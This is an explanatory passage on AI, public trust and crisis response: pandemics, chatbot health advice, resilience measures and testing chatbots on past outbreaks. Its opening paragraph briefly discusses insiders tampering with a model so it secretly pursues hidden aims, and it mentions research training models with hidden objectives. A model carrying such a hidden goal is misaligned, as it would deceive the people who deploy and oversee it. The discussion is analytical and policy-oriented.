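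The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a less visible kind of capture, in which a small group tampers with a model during its development so that it secretly pursues their aims. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but no one has established whether such tampering would be feasible in practice. Some experts think ordinary security measures would prevent it. Open political pressure on a company or agency requires no such technical skill, and there is already evidence that it works.

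Social media helped the people responding to a crisis only by carrying their messages. AI could also draft advice in dozens of languages, sort reports of symptoms or speed up the search for a vaccine. Results in hospitals justify some caution, though. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Overstretched staff may be especially likely to trust such a tool too much, a problem that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias.

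Designing a drug faster doesn't speed up every later step. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that clinical trials may delay new medicines, and suggest looking for safe ways to speed them up. During a pandemic, the public's willingness to take a vaccine would still be a limit, and very fast development could make people more hesitant. Many Americans held back in early 2021 because it seemed too soon. As AI shortens the rest of the process, the response will depend more on trust.

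### Catastrophes other than pandemics

Controlling a pandemic depends unusually heavily on public cooperation, because millions of people have to stay home, report symptoms or take a vaccine. The precedent applies most directly to another pandemic, including one that someone causes deliberately. It also applies to a chemical or nuclear accident, though people would have hours rather than months to decide whether to evacuate.

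Other dangers depend much less on what the public believes. A government could try to deflect an asteroid even if a third of its citizens thought the asteroid was a hoax, as long as the officials in charge believed the astronomers. The same may be true of a dangerous AI system, because regulators and company executives would make the urgent decisions. In that case, the more relevant lesson from health agencies would be that it matters who controls the institution, as it did in South Africa under Thabo Mbeki.

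Public opinion can still matter before such dangers arise, by affecting whether an agency has the money and legal powers it needs. Schroeder and colleagues worry about campaigns that slowly spread doubt about courts, electoral commissions and statistics offices. A campaign against a safety regulator could work the same way, but COVID-19 provides little evidence about how much AI would add to ordinary lobbying.

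### What to do before the next crisis

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* that governments face a dilemma, because they need evidence to govern AI well but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is a good reason to take precautions now if they sacrifice little, but a weaker reason for restrictions that sacrifice a lot, since both AI's possible harms and the benefits lost to restrictions are uncertain.

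People who think AI is likely to weaken institutions mostly want better ways to detect manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for accounts that coordinate suspiciously, rather than judge whether posts are true. That would avoid repeating Facebook's mistake about the origin of the virus, but it could also flag real protesters, who coordinate too. Schroeder and colleagues also want developers to test how persuasive their models are before release, and an international network of researchers to publish verified reports of campaigns. This network could replace some of the watchdogs that have closed since 2024.

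Simon, Altay and Mercier think fears about AI misinformation are overblown. They credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies, and would rather spend money on strengthening the institutions these people work for. They also warn that alarm about AI could reduce trust in accurate news.

Kapoor and his co-authors fall between these positions. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. They think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also think resilience, the ability to withstand harm when prevention fails, is the most neglected defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments can build resilience without sweeping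 new powers over AI, but have been reluctant to invest in it.

For pandemics, some of the best resilience measures don't require people to trust anyone. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. The foundation has ties to an AI company with an interest in defences that don't limit AI, but the case for clean air doesn't depend on who argues for it. If air cleaning in the earlier example reduced the number of people each case infects from 3 to 2.5, the vaccination threshold would fall from 74% to 67%. An outbreak at 69% coverage would then shrink even if no one else were persuaded to get vaccinated.

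Under all of these views, agencies should also say early on how sure they are and what would change their advice. Michael Bang Petersen's experiments suggest that this reduces compliance somewhat at first but protects trust. It also gives chatbots something accurate to repeat while evidence is still limited.

Countries should also keep several sources of health advice that can disagree, such as medical societies, universities and regional health departments, each with its own experts and funding. When a chatbot finds that these sources conflict, it should tell the user. But it shouldn't present the two sides as equally credible when, for example, a medical society has dozens of studies supporting its position and an official has none.

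Health agencies and AI companies could test chatbots on past crises before a new one begins. Researchers could give a chatbot only the documents available in early March 2020 and ask whether to wear a mask or whether the virus spreads through the air. They would check whether it expressed uncertainty, how quickly its answers changed once they added newer guidance, and whether it did as well in Lingala as in English. A model's training data may include what happened later, so they would also need tests based on invented diseases. These tests should stay off the public web, since chatbots have already described a disease invented by scientists as real.

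Researchers will also need access to what chatbots tell people. During an outbreak, companies could report each day how many people asked about it, in which languages and on which subjects, and let approved researchers read a random sample of answers with personal details removed. Companies and researchers should agree on privacy rules before an outbreak, because negotiating them could take longer than the first wave of an epidemic.
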